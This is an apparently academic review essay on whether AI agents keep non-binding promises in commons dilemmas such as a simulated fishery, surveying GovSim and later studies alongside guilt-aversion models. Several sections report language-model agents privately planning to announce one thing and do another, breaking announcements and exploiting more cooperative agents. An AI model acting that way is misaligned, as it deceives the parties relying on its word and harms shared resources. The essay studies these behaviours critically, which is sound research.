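# Whether Artificial Agents Lack What Makes Human Promises Work in Shared-Resource Dilemmas

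## Promises in a shared-resource dilemma, and the argument about machines

In a shared-resource dilemma, several users draw on a common stock, and each gains by taking more, but all lose if everyone does. Standard examples are fish stocks, pastures, groundwater and clean air. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its popular name, the tragedy of the commons, and concluded that users could escape it only through "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". The evidence since then is more encouraging. Pavitt (2018), in *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, points to dozens of laboratory studies in which groups willingly protected a common stock, and to a cooperative of Spanish farmers that shares out water under rules it wrote down in 1435, after following them for about two centuries. In experiments, the chance to talk is one of the strongest aids to restraint.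 People discuss the problem, promise to hold back, and mostly keep their promises, even where nobody could force them to.

According to one explanation, promises that nobody enforces still restrain people because of four features of human life. People feel guilty when they let others down. They think of themselves as members of a group. A reputation for breaking promises follows them from one relationship into the next. And the words "I promise" get their meaning from a social practice in which speakers take on obligations and other people hold them to it. Artificial agents may have none of these features, yet they can produce very convincing promises. If the explanation is right, agreements among such agents could be much less reliable than they sound.

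### Five fishers and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulated fishery to test language models. A lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, five fishers privately choose how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the lake is full and each fisher takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and the five can repeat this catch every month indefinitely.

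The sustainable harvest is the most that the fishers can take now without leaving a smaller stock next month. If the stock is *h* tons and the total catch is *x* tons, next month's stock is 2(*h* − *x*), which is at least *h* as long as *x* is no more than *h*/2. The five fishers can therefore take half the stock between them, or a tenth each if they split it equally.

If one fisher takes 20 tons while the other four keep to 10 each, the catch is 60 tons and 40 remain. The stock then recovers only to 80, and the sustainable harvest falls to 8 tons each. If all five keep taking the same amounts, the stock drops to 40 after the second month and the lake is empty in the third. The group can instead restore the stock to 100 tons by catching only 6 tons each in the second month, which leaves 50 in the water.

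The temptation comes from sharing the loss equally, as the group did in the repair. The greedy fisher gained 10 tons and then gave up 4, ending 6 ahead, while the other four gained nothing and gave up 4 each. Every extra ton reduces the later catch by two tons, but the fisher who took it bears only a fifth of that loss, or 0.4 tons. A sole owner of the lake would bear the whole loss and so would never take the extra ton. Each of the five fishers has reason to take it, but if they all take 12 tons instead of 10, each gains 2 and then gives up 4.

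### Why talk ought to change little

Suppose the fishers can talk before they choose. Their messages cost nothing to send, and no outside party enforces them. Economists call this non-binding talk "cheap talk." A fisher who says "I'll take ten tons" might be making an announcement, which is a public statement of what the speaker will do, or a promise, which is an announcement that also puts the speaker under an obligation to someone to do it.

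Standard game theory gives little weight to either. In the simplest case, the fishers have one month left and care only about their own catch. Each does best by taking more, whatever the others do, so hearing promises of restraint doesn't change a fisher's best move. The promises also carry no information. A speaker who plans to take 10 tons and one who plans to take 40 both want the others to hold back, so both will say "ten", and a sensible listener will ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes the usual view that messages that don't directly affect payoffs can always end up as babble, and can inform only when the parties' interests are close enough. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) models firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for one. Talk helped the firms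 partly coordinate, but even a small conflict of interest ruled out complete coordination.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) rejected both the theoretical view that talk is always worthless and the view that it generally leads to efficient results. The laboratory evidence in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* supports them. Messages helped more than seeing the other player's previous move in games that gave speakers reason to be truthful, and less in games that did not.

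The bigger exception is a relationship with no fixed end. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) describe the two-person case, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in *Playing Against the Machine*. Each player earns 30 points a round if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 37 and the cooperator earns nothing. After each round, the game has a 0.8 probability of continuing, so a pair plays five rounds on average. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Steady cooperation earns an average of 5 × 30 = 150 points, while defecting from the start earns an average of 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if the probability of another round is at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35.

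But a player who expects defection does best by defecting, so mutual defection is stable as well. Which pattern a pair falls into depends on what each expects of the other, and talk can change that. For this to work, Anwar and Georgalos note, a speaker's statements have to be informative about what the speaker will do, and the listener has to believe them. Guilt doesn't come into it. Two perfectly selfish players could talk their way into lasting cooperation. (The lake is harder, because a fisher who answers a breach by overfishing also hurts the three who kept their word.)

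### What people do after talking

Human groups show more restraint after talking. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, pooled 191 comparisons from 76 studies in which participants either could or could not communicate, and found that communication raised cooperation by 0.46 standard deviations. If cooperation is normally distributed, the average person in a talking group cooperated more than about two thirds of the people in silent groups. The games were prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which people pay into a common pot. These are closely related to the lake dilemma, but they don't involve drawing on a shared stock. Results also varied so much that a new study could easily find no effect or a negative one. A smaller, earlier analysis, Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), found a larger average effect, and a much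 stronger one for face-to-face talk than for written messages. Most artificial agents exchange only written messages.

In Pavitt's own experiments with shared stocks, almost every group that could talk agreed on roughly equal harvests and stuck to them, and groups did better when the plan was specific ("five points each round") than when it was vague. Field cases need more care. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, challenged the common assumption that people cannot commit themselves credibly against strong temptation unless an outsider enforces the deal. The fishers, irrigators and herders they had in mind did without a state, but they did not rely on talk alone. They also watched one another and punished cheats, as the abstract of an earlier version of the paper makes explicit.

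Researchers still disagree about why talking increases cooperation. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, tried to separate the causes with 216 villagers in northern Namibia, who played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Some groups didn't talk at all, some talked about a set topic before they had heard of the game, and some discussed the game itself. Talking about the set topic raised contributions, and talking about the game raised them further. Discussing the game also helped people understand it, but better understanding did not explain the higher contributions. The villagers' expectations of one another did not change much either. This last result fits poorly with the idea that talk works by changing predictions about others, and Hoenow and Pourviseh took it as a hint that people felt they ought to do what they had said. They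 also review earlier experiments in which participants could communicate only the amount they intended to give. This did not help, and in one experiment it made things worse.

A promise-keeping mechanism is anything that makes a speaker more likely to do what it promised because it promised. The villagers who talked before they knew about the game had promised nothing, so such a mechanism cannot explain the effect that talking had on them. An explanation of promise-keeping therefore accounts for at most part of what talk does for people.

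### Two kinds of artificial agent

"Artificial agent" covers two different kinds of system. One is the reinforcement learner, which learns how to behave by trial and error, using a numerical reward. In Q-learning, a simple version, the program estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates the estimate using the reward it receives. On the lake, its reward would be tons of fish. Such a system starts with no representation of a promise. If it can send messages, a message is one more action, and "ten tons" gains meaning only if the learners' rewards happen to make it useful.

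A language-model agent chooses its messages and actions with a large language model, a network trained on an enormous quantity of human text. In the fishery simulation of Piatti and colleagues, such an agent reads a description of the lake, states how much it will catch, and then discusses the results with the others in ordinary English. Its training text includes much of what people have written about promises, including how they behave and what they say they feel after breaking one. Anwar and Georgalos treat it as an open question whether this fluency is enough to produce the effects that talk has between people.

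The two kinds overlap, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. Still, evidence about one may not apply to the other. Anwar and Georgalos describe two experiments by Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Q-learning programs responded to the chance of another round and to the reward for cooperating, much as people do, though they cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky. A pair of agents running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cooperated at high rates and hardly responded to either factor. An observer could mistake that sort of agreeableness for promise-keeping.

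### The argument

Put together, the case against trusting agreements among machines runs like this:

1. Human promises work because of guilt, group identity, reputation and words whose meaning rests on a social practice.
2. Artificial agents lack these.
3. Nothing else does their work.
4. So agreement among artificial agents is unreliable, and it misleads whoever trusts it.

This version of the argument combines claims from several authors. *The Agent Economy* (2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. It argues that human trust grows out of social relationships, affiliations and legal consequences, whereas nobody can "shame" an agent into compliance, or imprison or fine it in any meaningful way. But it doesn't discuss group identity or the meaning of words, and the remedy it proposes is technical enforcement through cryptographic signatures and programs that carry out agreed terms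 automatically. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) adds that a good reputation restrains an agent only because it brings in future business. If new identities are cheap to create, one operator can run many agents at once, and no single agent's record is worth much. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents so far have no equivalent of the legal names and registration that people and firms have. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a related worry about promisers too invulnerable for any penalty to hurt.

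The opening claim about people needs to be more precise about whether a promise needs all four supports or only one. Hoenow and Pourviseh report that written messages, which are often anonymous, still raise cooperation, though less than conversation does. A reputation can hardly follow someone nobody can identify, so people can manage without at least one of the four. If any one support is enough, the argument has to show that artificial agents lack all four.

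The weakest step in the argument seems to be the claim that machines have no substitute for what makes human promises work, since there are many candidates. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists contracts and hardware as ways for agents to bind themselves, along with reputation, which serves as a kind of collateral. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents might themselves be commitment devices, since they could carry out actions when complicated conditions, fixed in advance, are met. It also warns that the same ability would help with extortion. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites research in which reinforcement learners cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with each other.

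Most of these candidates don't address the claim, though. Once a contract takes fish away from whoever overfishes, the talk becomes binding. The contract shows that machines can cooperate without relying on promises, but not whether their promises work. Two candidates do address the claim. One is the open-ended relationship, in which even selfish players have reason to do as they said. The other is an agent designed to keep its word. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers something similar for legal rules: an agent that treated the law as a source of obligations would, at least in theory, comply even without sanctions.

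The argument's conclusion is stronger than its premises support. Suppose an agent takes 10 tons every month out of habit and announces that it will. Others can rely on the announcement as a forecast, even though promising made no difference to what the agent did. If the premises hold, they show only that the promise adds no protection, so it will not restrain the agent when temptation grows and the habit gives way. How often this matters is an empirical question. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models departed from their public announcements in 56.6% of scenarios across six games, one of them a fishery. But the experimenters had assigned those announcements, and a person might not feel bound by words someone else supplied either. In the fishery of Piatti and colleagues, where the agents spoke for themselves, all but the most powerful models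 failed to sustain the stock. Also, an unreliable agreement misleads people only if they believe it.

### Three things "lack" can mean

The claim that artificial agents lack what makes human promises work could mean three things. It could mean that they have no feelings, so an agent that takes 20 tons after promising 10 feels no guilt or sense of having let its group down. It could mean that promises do not affect their behaviour, so an agent that has promised to take 10 tons is no more likely to do so than if it had said nothing, and holds back no more when others are counting on it. Or it could mean that others cannot hold them to account, because they have no lasting name for a record to attach to, no property to lose and no membership that others could withdraw.

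A person can feel terrible about breaking a promise and still take the 20 tons. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that an artificial agent can carry out a cooperative strategy without sharing human motives, while the people it deals with grant it a weaker claim to be treated well in return. Such an agent has the disposition to cooperate but a weaker social position, whatever it does or doesn't feel. Computer scientists have long made a similar distinction. *Empty Commitments* (2026) recounts how research on software agents first defined commitment as an agent's persistence in its own intentions and later as a social relation between agents, with neither definition including feeling.

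Only disposition and social position bear directly on whether a promise is kept. If two fishers have the same dispositions and social position, they take the same catch in the same circumstances and leave the lake in the same state, even if one feels guilt and the other feels nothing. Feeling matters to promise-keeping in people because it produces the disposition. Someone who expects to feel bad about taking 20 tons takes 10, so feeling is a good guide to how a person will act. A machine's lack of feeling doesn't by itself show that it won't keep its word, since training might produce the same disposition in another way. Feeling could still matter to other questions, such as whether a machine that breaks its word deserves blame.

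Social position works through consequences, so a fisher with a good reputation to lose has a reason to take only 10 tons, even without any scruples. But consequences restrain only those who respond to them, and *Superintelligence and Law* raises the possibility that sanctions would not deter AI agents at all, because their motivations may be so unlike those of people and companies. A reinforcement learner that loses reward whenever the others shut it out of the lake will probably learn to avoid being shut out, but a language-model agent that is instructed to catch fish and has no memory of last month may not. In that case, the consequences have to fall on the person or company that runs it.

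Agents can also break promises for reasons unrelated to their motives. *Empty Commitments* concerns agents that promise things their setup gives them no means of doing. An agent that cannot recall in March what it promised in February may well overfish, even if it is capable of guilt.

A disposition is the easiest of the three to test. A researcher can give an agent the same temptation with and without a promise to keep its catch to 10 tons, then compare the catches. Without that comparison, many months of 10-ton catches prove little, because the agent might have taken 10 tons anyway.

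## What language models do after they announce a plan

GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, compared agents that could talk to each other with agents that could not. This is close to the comparison needed to test promise-keeping, though talking is not the same as promising. The simulation has three scenarios with the same arithmetic: a lake that can be overfished, a pasture that shepherds can overgraze, and a river that factory owners can pollute. In each, five agents running on the same model share the resource for up to twelve months, and it collapses for good if fewer than 5 of its 100 units remain.

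Each month, the agents talk only after the simulation has revealed what each of them took, so what they say can affect only later months. The first harvest happens before any discussion.

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53% of its runs. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and most models never did. Four of them, including Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3 70B, took everything at the first harvest in every run. Those failures can't count as broken promises, because the agents had not yet said anything.

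To measure the effect of discussion, Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs. Without it, the agents overused the resource by 22%. A language model classified the utterances from the groups that did talk as 54% negotiation, 45% information sharing, and 1% excuses or punishment. (The paper's introduction puts negotiation at 62%.) "Negotiation" covers persuading, seeking consensus and disagreeing. The scheme has no category for promises, so it doesn't measure how many the agents made or kept.

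### Did talk commit the agents, or teach them the sum?

Talk could have helped in two ways. An agent that said it would take 10 tons might have taken no more than that because it had said so. Or the agents that had not worked out that 10 tons was the right amount might have learned it from the conversation.

Much of the evidence favours poor arithmetic as the explanation for overharvesting. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest with no group to consider, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this question also kept the resource alive longer. In another test, the researchers added one sentence to each agent's memory, which gave the sustainable harvest and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than that. The groups then survived four months longer on average.

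Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment and got the same passes and failures for the models they retested. They also tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Without the added sentence, its agents took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake, but with it they took exactly 10 tons each in every month of the year. The first 10-ton harvest could not have resulted from a promise, because the agents had not yet spoken to each other.

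The stronger evidence comes from GPT-4o, which had survived all twelve months without the sentence but caught only about 6 tons per agent per month. With the sentence, its catch rose to nearly 10. Piatti and colleagues introduced the sentence as a moral prompt, and it is partly one, since it asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But a call for restraint would hardly make an agent fish more, whereas supplying a number the agents had lacked would explain both changes.

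Curvo and colleagues also tested groups of mixed models, in which talk directly changed an agent's behaviour. They put one GPT-4o-mini agent with four agents running on DeepSeek-V3, a strong model. The GPT-4o-mini agent took too much in the first month. In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent pointed this out and proposed a limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent, which had taken 20, offered to keep to 10 the next month if everyone else did. It then cut its catch, and these groups lasted the full year.

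The agent may have been keeping a promise, or it may have taken 10 tons because it had just learned that this was a sensible catch. The same model had taken 10 tons without promising anything when its memory included a sentence giving that figure.

The promise was also slightly wrong, because after one 20-ton catch the lake can sustain only 8 tons each. Five agents who kept the promise by taking 10 tons each from then on would shrink the lake from 80 tons to 60, then to 20, and empty it in the fourth month. The DeepSeek agents avoided this by taking less when the stock was too low to sustain 10 tons each. When four GPT-4 Turbo agents had the same companion, the lake lasted 3.7 months on average, about as long as it would if every agent took exactly 10 tons after the 20-ton catch.

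Better understanding did not explain why the Namibian villagers contributed more after talking, but it might account for most of the effect of talking on the language models of 2024 and 2025. None of these experiments included the condition that would settle this, in which every agent knows the sustainable number and only some can talk.

Curvo and colleagues found another reason to doubt that stated plans determined the outcome. They rewrote the fishery as a shared house in which rubbish piles up and the housemates must remove it. The mathematics stayed the same, yet nearly all the models that had emptied the lake now kept the house liveable for the year. The agents often proposed taking turns, which they had never done as fishers, but they only sometimes followed the rota. The change of story greatly affected the agents' behaviour, whether or not they stuck to the plan they had discussed.

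### A commons with no talk

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies newer models in a shared-resource dilemma where the agents can't communicate. Its example is an online service that many AI assistants use at once, without knowing one another or having any way to agree on limits.

In Willis and colleagues' version, each of *n* agents takes either a restrained share of the stock, *S*/2*n*, or an intensive one, *S*/*n*. If all take the restrained share, half the stock remains and grows back in full. If all take the intensive share even once, nothing remains. The researchers asked each model to write a strategy in English, under instructions to be either collective or selfish, and then to turn it into a computer program. This let them run groups of up to 256 agents over 20 rounds.

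Simulated users could then copy the choices of users whose assistants earned more. In larger groups, the population drifted towards selfish instructions, with poor results for everyone. The experiment had no condition in which the agents could talk, so it can't show whether announcements would have prevented the drift. It shows how much an agent's restraint can depend on what its user asked for, and that users have reason to ask for less restraint.

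This experiment also connects plans to actions in an unusual way. Once a model has turned its strategy into a program, the program runs as written, so the agent can't change course, although the model might have translated its plan badly. A developer can read the program in advance, but the other agents here could not, so the stated plan gave them no assurance of what the agent would do.

### Announcements the models did not choose

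GovSim measured harvests but did not count promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, published in April 2026, Shi and colleagues removed the conversation and recorded only whether a model did what it had supposedly announced.

In their three-player fishing game, each player catches between 0 and 5 fish. If the total exceeds 9, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, each player keeps its catch. The researchers give the model these rules and tell it that it has publicly announced a catch of, for example, 2, and that the other two players have announced 4 each. The model then chooses its catch. The researchers tested nine models on every distinct combination of announcements, asked each question five times, and counted a deviation if the most common answer differed from the model's announcement.

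The other five games involve a shared restaurant bill, a common fund, a joint project, a bar that is fun only when fewer than half the group goes, and a job that one volunteer must do for everyone. The overall deviation rate of 56.6% is an average over all six games, nine models, and group sizes of three, four and five.

The baseline for that figure is how often a model would deviate if it ignored its own announcement. Because the researchers assigned every possible announcement equally often, such a model would deviate in 50% of scenarios in the three games with two options and 83.3% in the three games with six, for an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini deviated in 66.7% of scenarios on average, Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 68.2%, and GPT-5 in 63.9%. As far as these figures show, having announced something made almost no difference to what those three models did.

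It did make a difference for other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56.6%, and Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 29.4%. The models differ most clearly in the common-fund game, because every token an agent keeps there benefits the agent and harms the group. GPT-5 deviated in 83% of those scenarios, the same rate as an agent that always gives nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 deviated in 42% to 49%, depending on group size, and Qwen3-30B never deviated.

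Qwen3-30B's answers could come from keeping its word or from repeating a number in its instructions, so it would be generous to call it the most honest of the nine models. Shi and colleagues published some of its reasoning, which includes the objection that catching more "would violate my promise". However, that reasoning concludes in favour of catching 0 fish, and the recorded catch is 5.

Shi and colleagues sorted the deviations by who gained, assuming that the other players did as they had announced:

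- A win-win deviation benefits the agent and leaves the group no worse off.
- A selfish deviation benefits the agent at the group's expense.
- An altruistic deviation helps the group without benefiting the agent.
- A sabotaging deviation helps neither.

The models were much more likely to depart from an announced plan when doing so hurt nobody. When a game offered the chance, they made win-win deviations 73% of the time, selfish ones 38%, altruistic ones 28% and sabotaging ones 19%.

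The fishing game has almost no selfish deviations because of its rules. A player that pushes the total over the limit gets nothing, so it can't profit by overfishing. If it catches 5 after announcing 1 and the total stays under the limit, the others lose nothing, and the scoring counts this as win-win. The game lasts one round and no stock carries over, so it lacks the gradual temptation of a real fishery, where each extra ton slightly reduces what everyone can catch later.

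Models sometimes deviated by taking less than they had announced. In the example above, the announced catches add up to 10 and would destroy the lake. A model that catches 1 fish instead of its announced 2 saves the lake and earns a fish, but the study counts this as a lie. If the model had caught 2, the study would have counted it as honest and recorded a "missed opportunity".

"Promise" may be the wrong word for what the models broke, because they had not chosen the announcements and nobody had asked them to commit to anything. Their instructions were to maximise their final payout and did not mention keeping one's word. The experiment measured how much a statement attributed to a model affects its choice when it has been instructed to pursue something else, and for some models the statement had no effect.

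### What the models said about deviating

Shi and colleagues also examined whether the models noticed when they deviated from their announced plans. They used GPT-5.1 to score the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations on a five-point scale. The lowest score meant the reasoning contained no mention of the announcement, and the highest meant it included strategic considerations, such as the possibility that others might deviate too.

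In about 54% of cases, the reasoning either ignored the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging any departure from it. The two smaller GPT-5 models, at 85% and 89%, account for much of this total. Unacknowledged deviations were a majority for only four of the nine models, although the paper's summary says most models. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 29%. Its reasoning was sometimes blunt, noting in one case that the rules contained "no enforcement mechanism for announcements".

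A model can also take a promise into account without writing about it, and some companies filter the reasoning they release. Still, the cases where the reasoning doesn't mention the promise fit the baseline calculation. GPT-5-mini rarely mentioned its announcement and chose as though it had made none. It seems to have treated the announcement as irrelevant, which is a different fault from lying, because a liar uses the announcement to mislead others.

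### When the models write their own announcements

Shi and colleagues expected that a model which broke assigned announcements would probably break its own as well. A July follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let agents choose their own announcements in groups of five, over ten rounds of the same six games. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

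In each round, every agent writes a private plan stating what it intends to do and what it will say. The agents then make public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. Finally, each agent sees all the announcements and a reminder of its own plan, and privately chooses what to do. After the round, every agent learns what the others did. Each agent rates the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and those ratings go into its next plan.

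Comparing the announcement with the action shows whether an agent broke its word. Comparing the plan with the announcement shows whether it had intended to. The fishing game allows a total catch of 15, or 3 fish each. When all five agents ran on the same model, the results were:

| Model | Announcements broken, first round | Tenth round | Average | Average fish kept per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
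| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 71% | 74.2% | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 41% | 53.8% | 1.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31% | 7% | 10.1% | 2.05 |

The Llama agents mostly did what they said and ended with nearly twice as many fish. The Claude agents earned nothing in the first round, presumably because they overfished every lake. After that, their announcements became more reliable, though they still broke about two in five at the end. GPT-5.2 improved only a little.

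About 89% of the announcements that the Claude agents broke already conflicted with their private plans, compared with 54% for GPT-5.2. Nearly half of GPT-5.2's departures therefore came after it had heard the other agents. Those departures might be reactions to a lake that looked too crowded or too empty, and the break rate doesn't distinguish between taking more than announced and taking less.

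The instructions may have encouraged the planned cases. As in April, the agents were told to maximise their outcome. The planning stage then had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggested fairly strongly that the answers could differ. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan is itself text generated by the model and may not reflect how it reaches a decision. They also advise against using their rates as estimates for systems in real use.

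### Honest words and selfish deeds

No model reliably kept to its announced plans in all six games. Depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its plans 0% to 61.9% of the time, GPT-5.2 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama 4 Maverick 10.1% to 98.6%. The paper mistakenly attributes the lowest and highest of these rates, 0% and 98.6%, to the same model.

Claude's perfect score came in the joint project, where the reward depends on whoever works least. The Claude agents all announced full effort and delivered it in every round. But when the others are working fully, an agent that works less lowers its own reward, so the agents had no temptation to break their promises. The score is therefore evidence of coordination but only weak evidence of promise-keeping. This result fits the older finding that talk works best when speakers have reason to be truthful.

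The restaurant game does have a temptation, because the diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, and the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Each diner ends up with 3 points if all five order the cheap dish, and 2 if all order the expensive one. But a diner always does better by ordering the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the difference.

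GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game, in the way one would expect. Its agents said "cheap", ordered expensive, and got 2 points each. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4%, but its agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points, almost the best a group can do. The announcements of both models were nearly worthless if taken literally. One set of agents was greedier than its words and the other more considerate. (Anyone who noticed the pattern could have predicted the Llama agents' orders almost perfectly by assuming the opposite of what they said.)

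So how often agents break their announcements doesn't show whether they are selfish or cooperative. In the first round of the restaurant game, the Claude agents broke every announcement. In the second they broke 6%, and in later rounds between 12% and 28%. Throughout the game they kept ordering the expensive dish and earning 2 points, but after the first round they were more honest about what they would order.

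In the common fund, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke their announced plans less often over time, but only Claude also became more cooperative. Each agent starts with 5 tokens, and the group earns the most if everyone contributes all 5. GPT-5.2's break rate fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last. Its earnings in the last round imply an average contribution of less than a tenth of a token, so by then it was usually announcing that it would give little or nothing and following through. Claude's break rate fell from 100% to 8%, while its average contribution rose from zero to about 2 tokens.

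An agent can become reliable by changing what it does to fit what it said, which is how a promise-keeping mechanism works, or by changing what it says to fit what it was already going to do. Its announcements become good forecasts either way. In a fishery, a forecast of heavy fishing helps the other fishers plan, but it doesn't leave more fish in the lake.

### Groups that mix models

The agents in a real shared-resource dilemma will often come from different companies. Shi and colleagues tested mixed groups by placing one or two agents of one model among agents of another. In the restaurant game, a lone Llama agent averaged 0.82 points among four GPT agents, who averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 against their 2.62. Letting it announce last, after it had heard everyone else, lowered its score in both groups.

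Shi and colleagues attribute these gaps to differences in how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama treats the others' announcements as commitments and orders the cheap dish when they announce "cheap". GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive dish regardless, so Llama helps pay for their meals.

The account is plausible for the groups with GPT, whose agents broke 79% of their announcements. It doesn't fit the Claude groups well, because the four Claude agents broke only 14% of theirs. Since they were ordering the expensive dish, they must usually have announced that they would. The lone Llama agent lost the most in these groups, even though the Claude agents mostly told it the truth. Its order matched a Claude agent's announcement only 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

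If the majority always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about three rounds out of ten among GPT agents and in about half among Claude agents. Among other Llama agents, it had ordered the cheap dish nearly every time. It adapted to selfish agents, but not enough to protect itself. A lingering habit of ordering the cheap dish would explain its loss at least as well as misplaced trust in what the others said.

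Another result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Llama tends to be exploited. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 points each and the GPT agents about 1.5. Two cooperative newcomers would be unlikely to finish so far ahead, and the paper's explanation doesn't cover this case.

Mixed groups of Claude and GPT had no gap. Everyone ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points. According to Shi and colleagues, the agents began by announcing "cheap" and soon learned to announce "expensive" truthfully. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, but their earnings did not improve. High trust scores among agents may therefore be no indication of how well the group is doing.

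Fishing produced similar but smaller gaps. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents kept 3.58 fish per round, while the others kept about 2.1 each. A single GPT agent kept 2.77, while the others kept about 2. The Llama agents' moderation left room under the limit, and the single Claude or GPT agent used it to catch more. This can be a problem even if the lake doesn't collapse, because in a fishery with a lasting stock, the moderate agents would be conserving fish for someone else to catch.

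### Whether the agents lack a promise-keeping mechanism

The second premise of the case against machine agreements is that artificial agents lack the four supports of human promises. A break rate can't show which of these supports is absent, and even a low rate doesn't show that any of them is present. Llama 4 Maverick kept nine in ten of its announcements on the lake, but the July experiment had no silent groups for comparison.

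The April experiment is artificial, but it is better suited to this question because the researchers varied only the announcement, so any effect on the action must come from it. The announcement had no overall effect on GPT-5-mini's actions, as the premise predicts. It had some effect on those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B, so the premise is too broad if it means that a language model's stated intention never affects what it does. It is still unclear whether these two models were keeping their word or copying a number.

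Combining the two designs could help show whether agents keep their word or merely copy the number in the announcement. Agents would write their own announcements, and some would then see an altered version before choosing. An agent that merely copies would follow the altered number, while one that keeps its word should object or return to what it first said. At least some groups should also play without being told to maximise their payout, because an agent that breaks its word under that instruction may be obeying its user, which is a different obstacle from being unable to be bound by a promise.

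For now, the safest reading is that these models had no general disposition to keep their word that was strong enough to hold across games and against an instruction to maximise. The same model could be dependable in a game about a lake and unreliable in one about a restaurant bill. To rely on an announcement by one of these models or a later one, someone would need to have watched that agent in the same kind of situation, with the same partners, and with something to gain by breaking its word.

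## Guilt and the preference for keeping one's word

A fisher who has promised to take 10 tons may hold back to avoid feeling guilty. Economists have made this idea precise enough to test. What they call guilt aversion is a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expect. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg gave it a formula in 2007. When one person's choice affects one other, the chooser maximises

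own payoff − *θ* × max(0, *E* − *R*)

Here *R* is what the other person receives, and *E* is what the chooser believes that person expected to receive. The weight *θ* measures how sensitive the chooser is to guilt. At a weight of 0.5, letting someone down by $10 is as bad as losing $5. The chooser feels no guilt if the other person receives at least *E*.

On this account, a promise works only by raising what the other person expects. The formula has no term for the promise itself, so an expectation from habit or rumour would have the same effect.

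The rival explanation is a preference for keeping one's word, a motive to do what one promised regardless of what the other party expects. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount, *k*, from the payoff of anyone who breaks a promise. The amount is the same whether or not the other person believed the promise and whether or not breaking it does harm.

### Guilt on the lake

Guilt and the preference for keeping one's word can lead to different catches. Suppose five fishers have agreed that each will take a tenth of the stock every month. The lake is full, at 100 tons, and three months remain after this one. If everyone keeps to the rule, each fisher catches 10 tons a month.

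One fisher considers taking 20 tons now and then returning to the rule. The stock would then recover only to 80 tons and stay there, so everyone would catch 8 tons instead of 10 in each of the three remaining months. That fisher would gain 10 tons now and lose 6 later, for a net gain of 4. The other four would lose 6 tons each, or 24 in all.

If the greedy fisher believes the others are counting on the rule, and feels guilty towards each of them, overfishing is worth 4 − 24*θ*. This is negative whenever the weight *θ* is above one sixth, so a fisher can care almost six times as much about their own fish as about disappointing the others and still hold back.

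Distrust raises this threshold. Suppose the fisher believes the others see a 50% chance that the fisher will cheat. Each of them then expects to lose 3 tons. If the fisher cheats, each loses only 3 tons more than expected, so the total disappointment is 12 tons and the weight has to exceed one third. If the fisher believes the others are certain of the cheating, it disappoints nobody, and guilt has no effect at any weight.

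The end of the season matters too:

| Months left after the breach | Net gain to the cheat (tons) | Loss to the other four (tons) | Guilt weight that prevents it | Cost of breaking one's word that prevents it (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 24 | above 1/6 | above 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | above 3/8 | above 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | above 1 | above 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | none is enough | above 10 |

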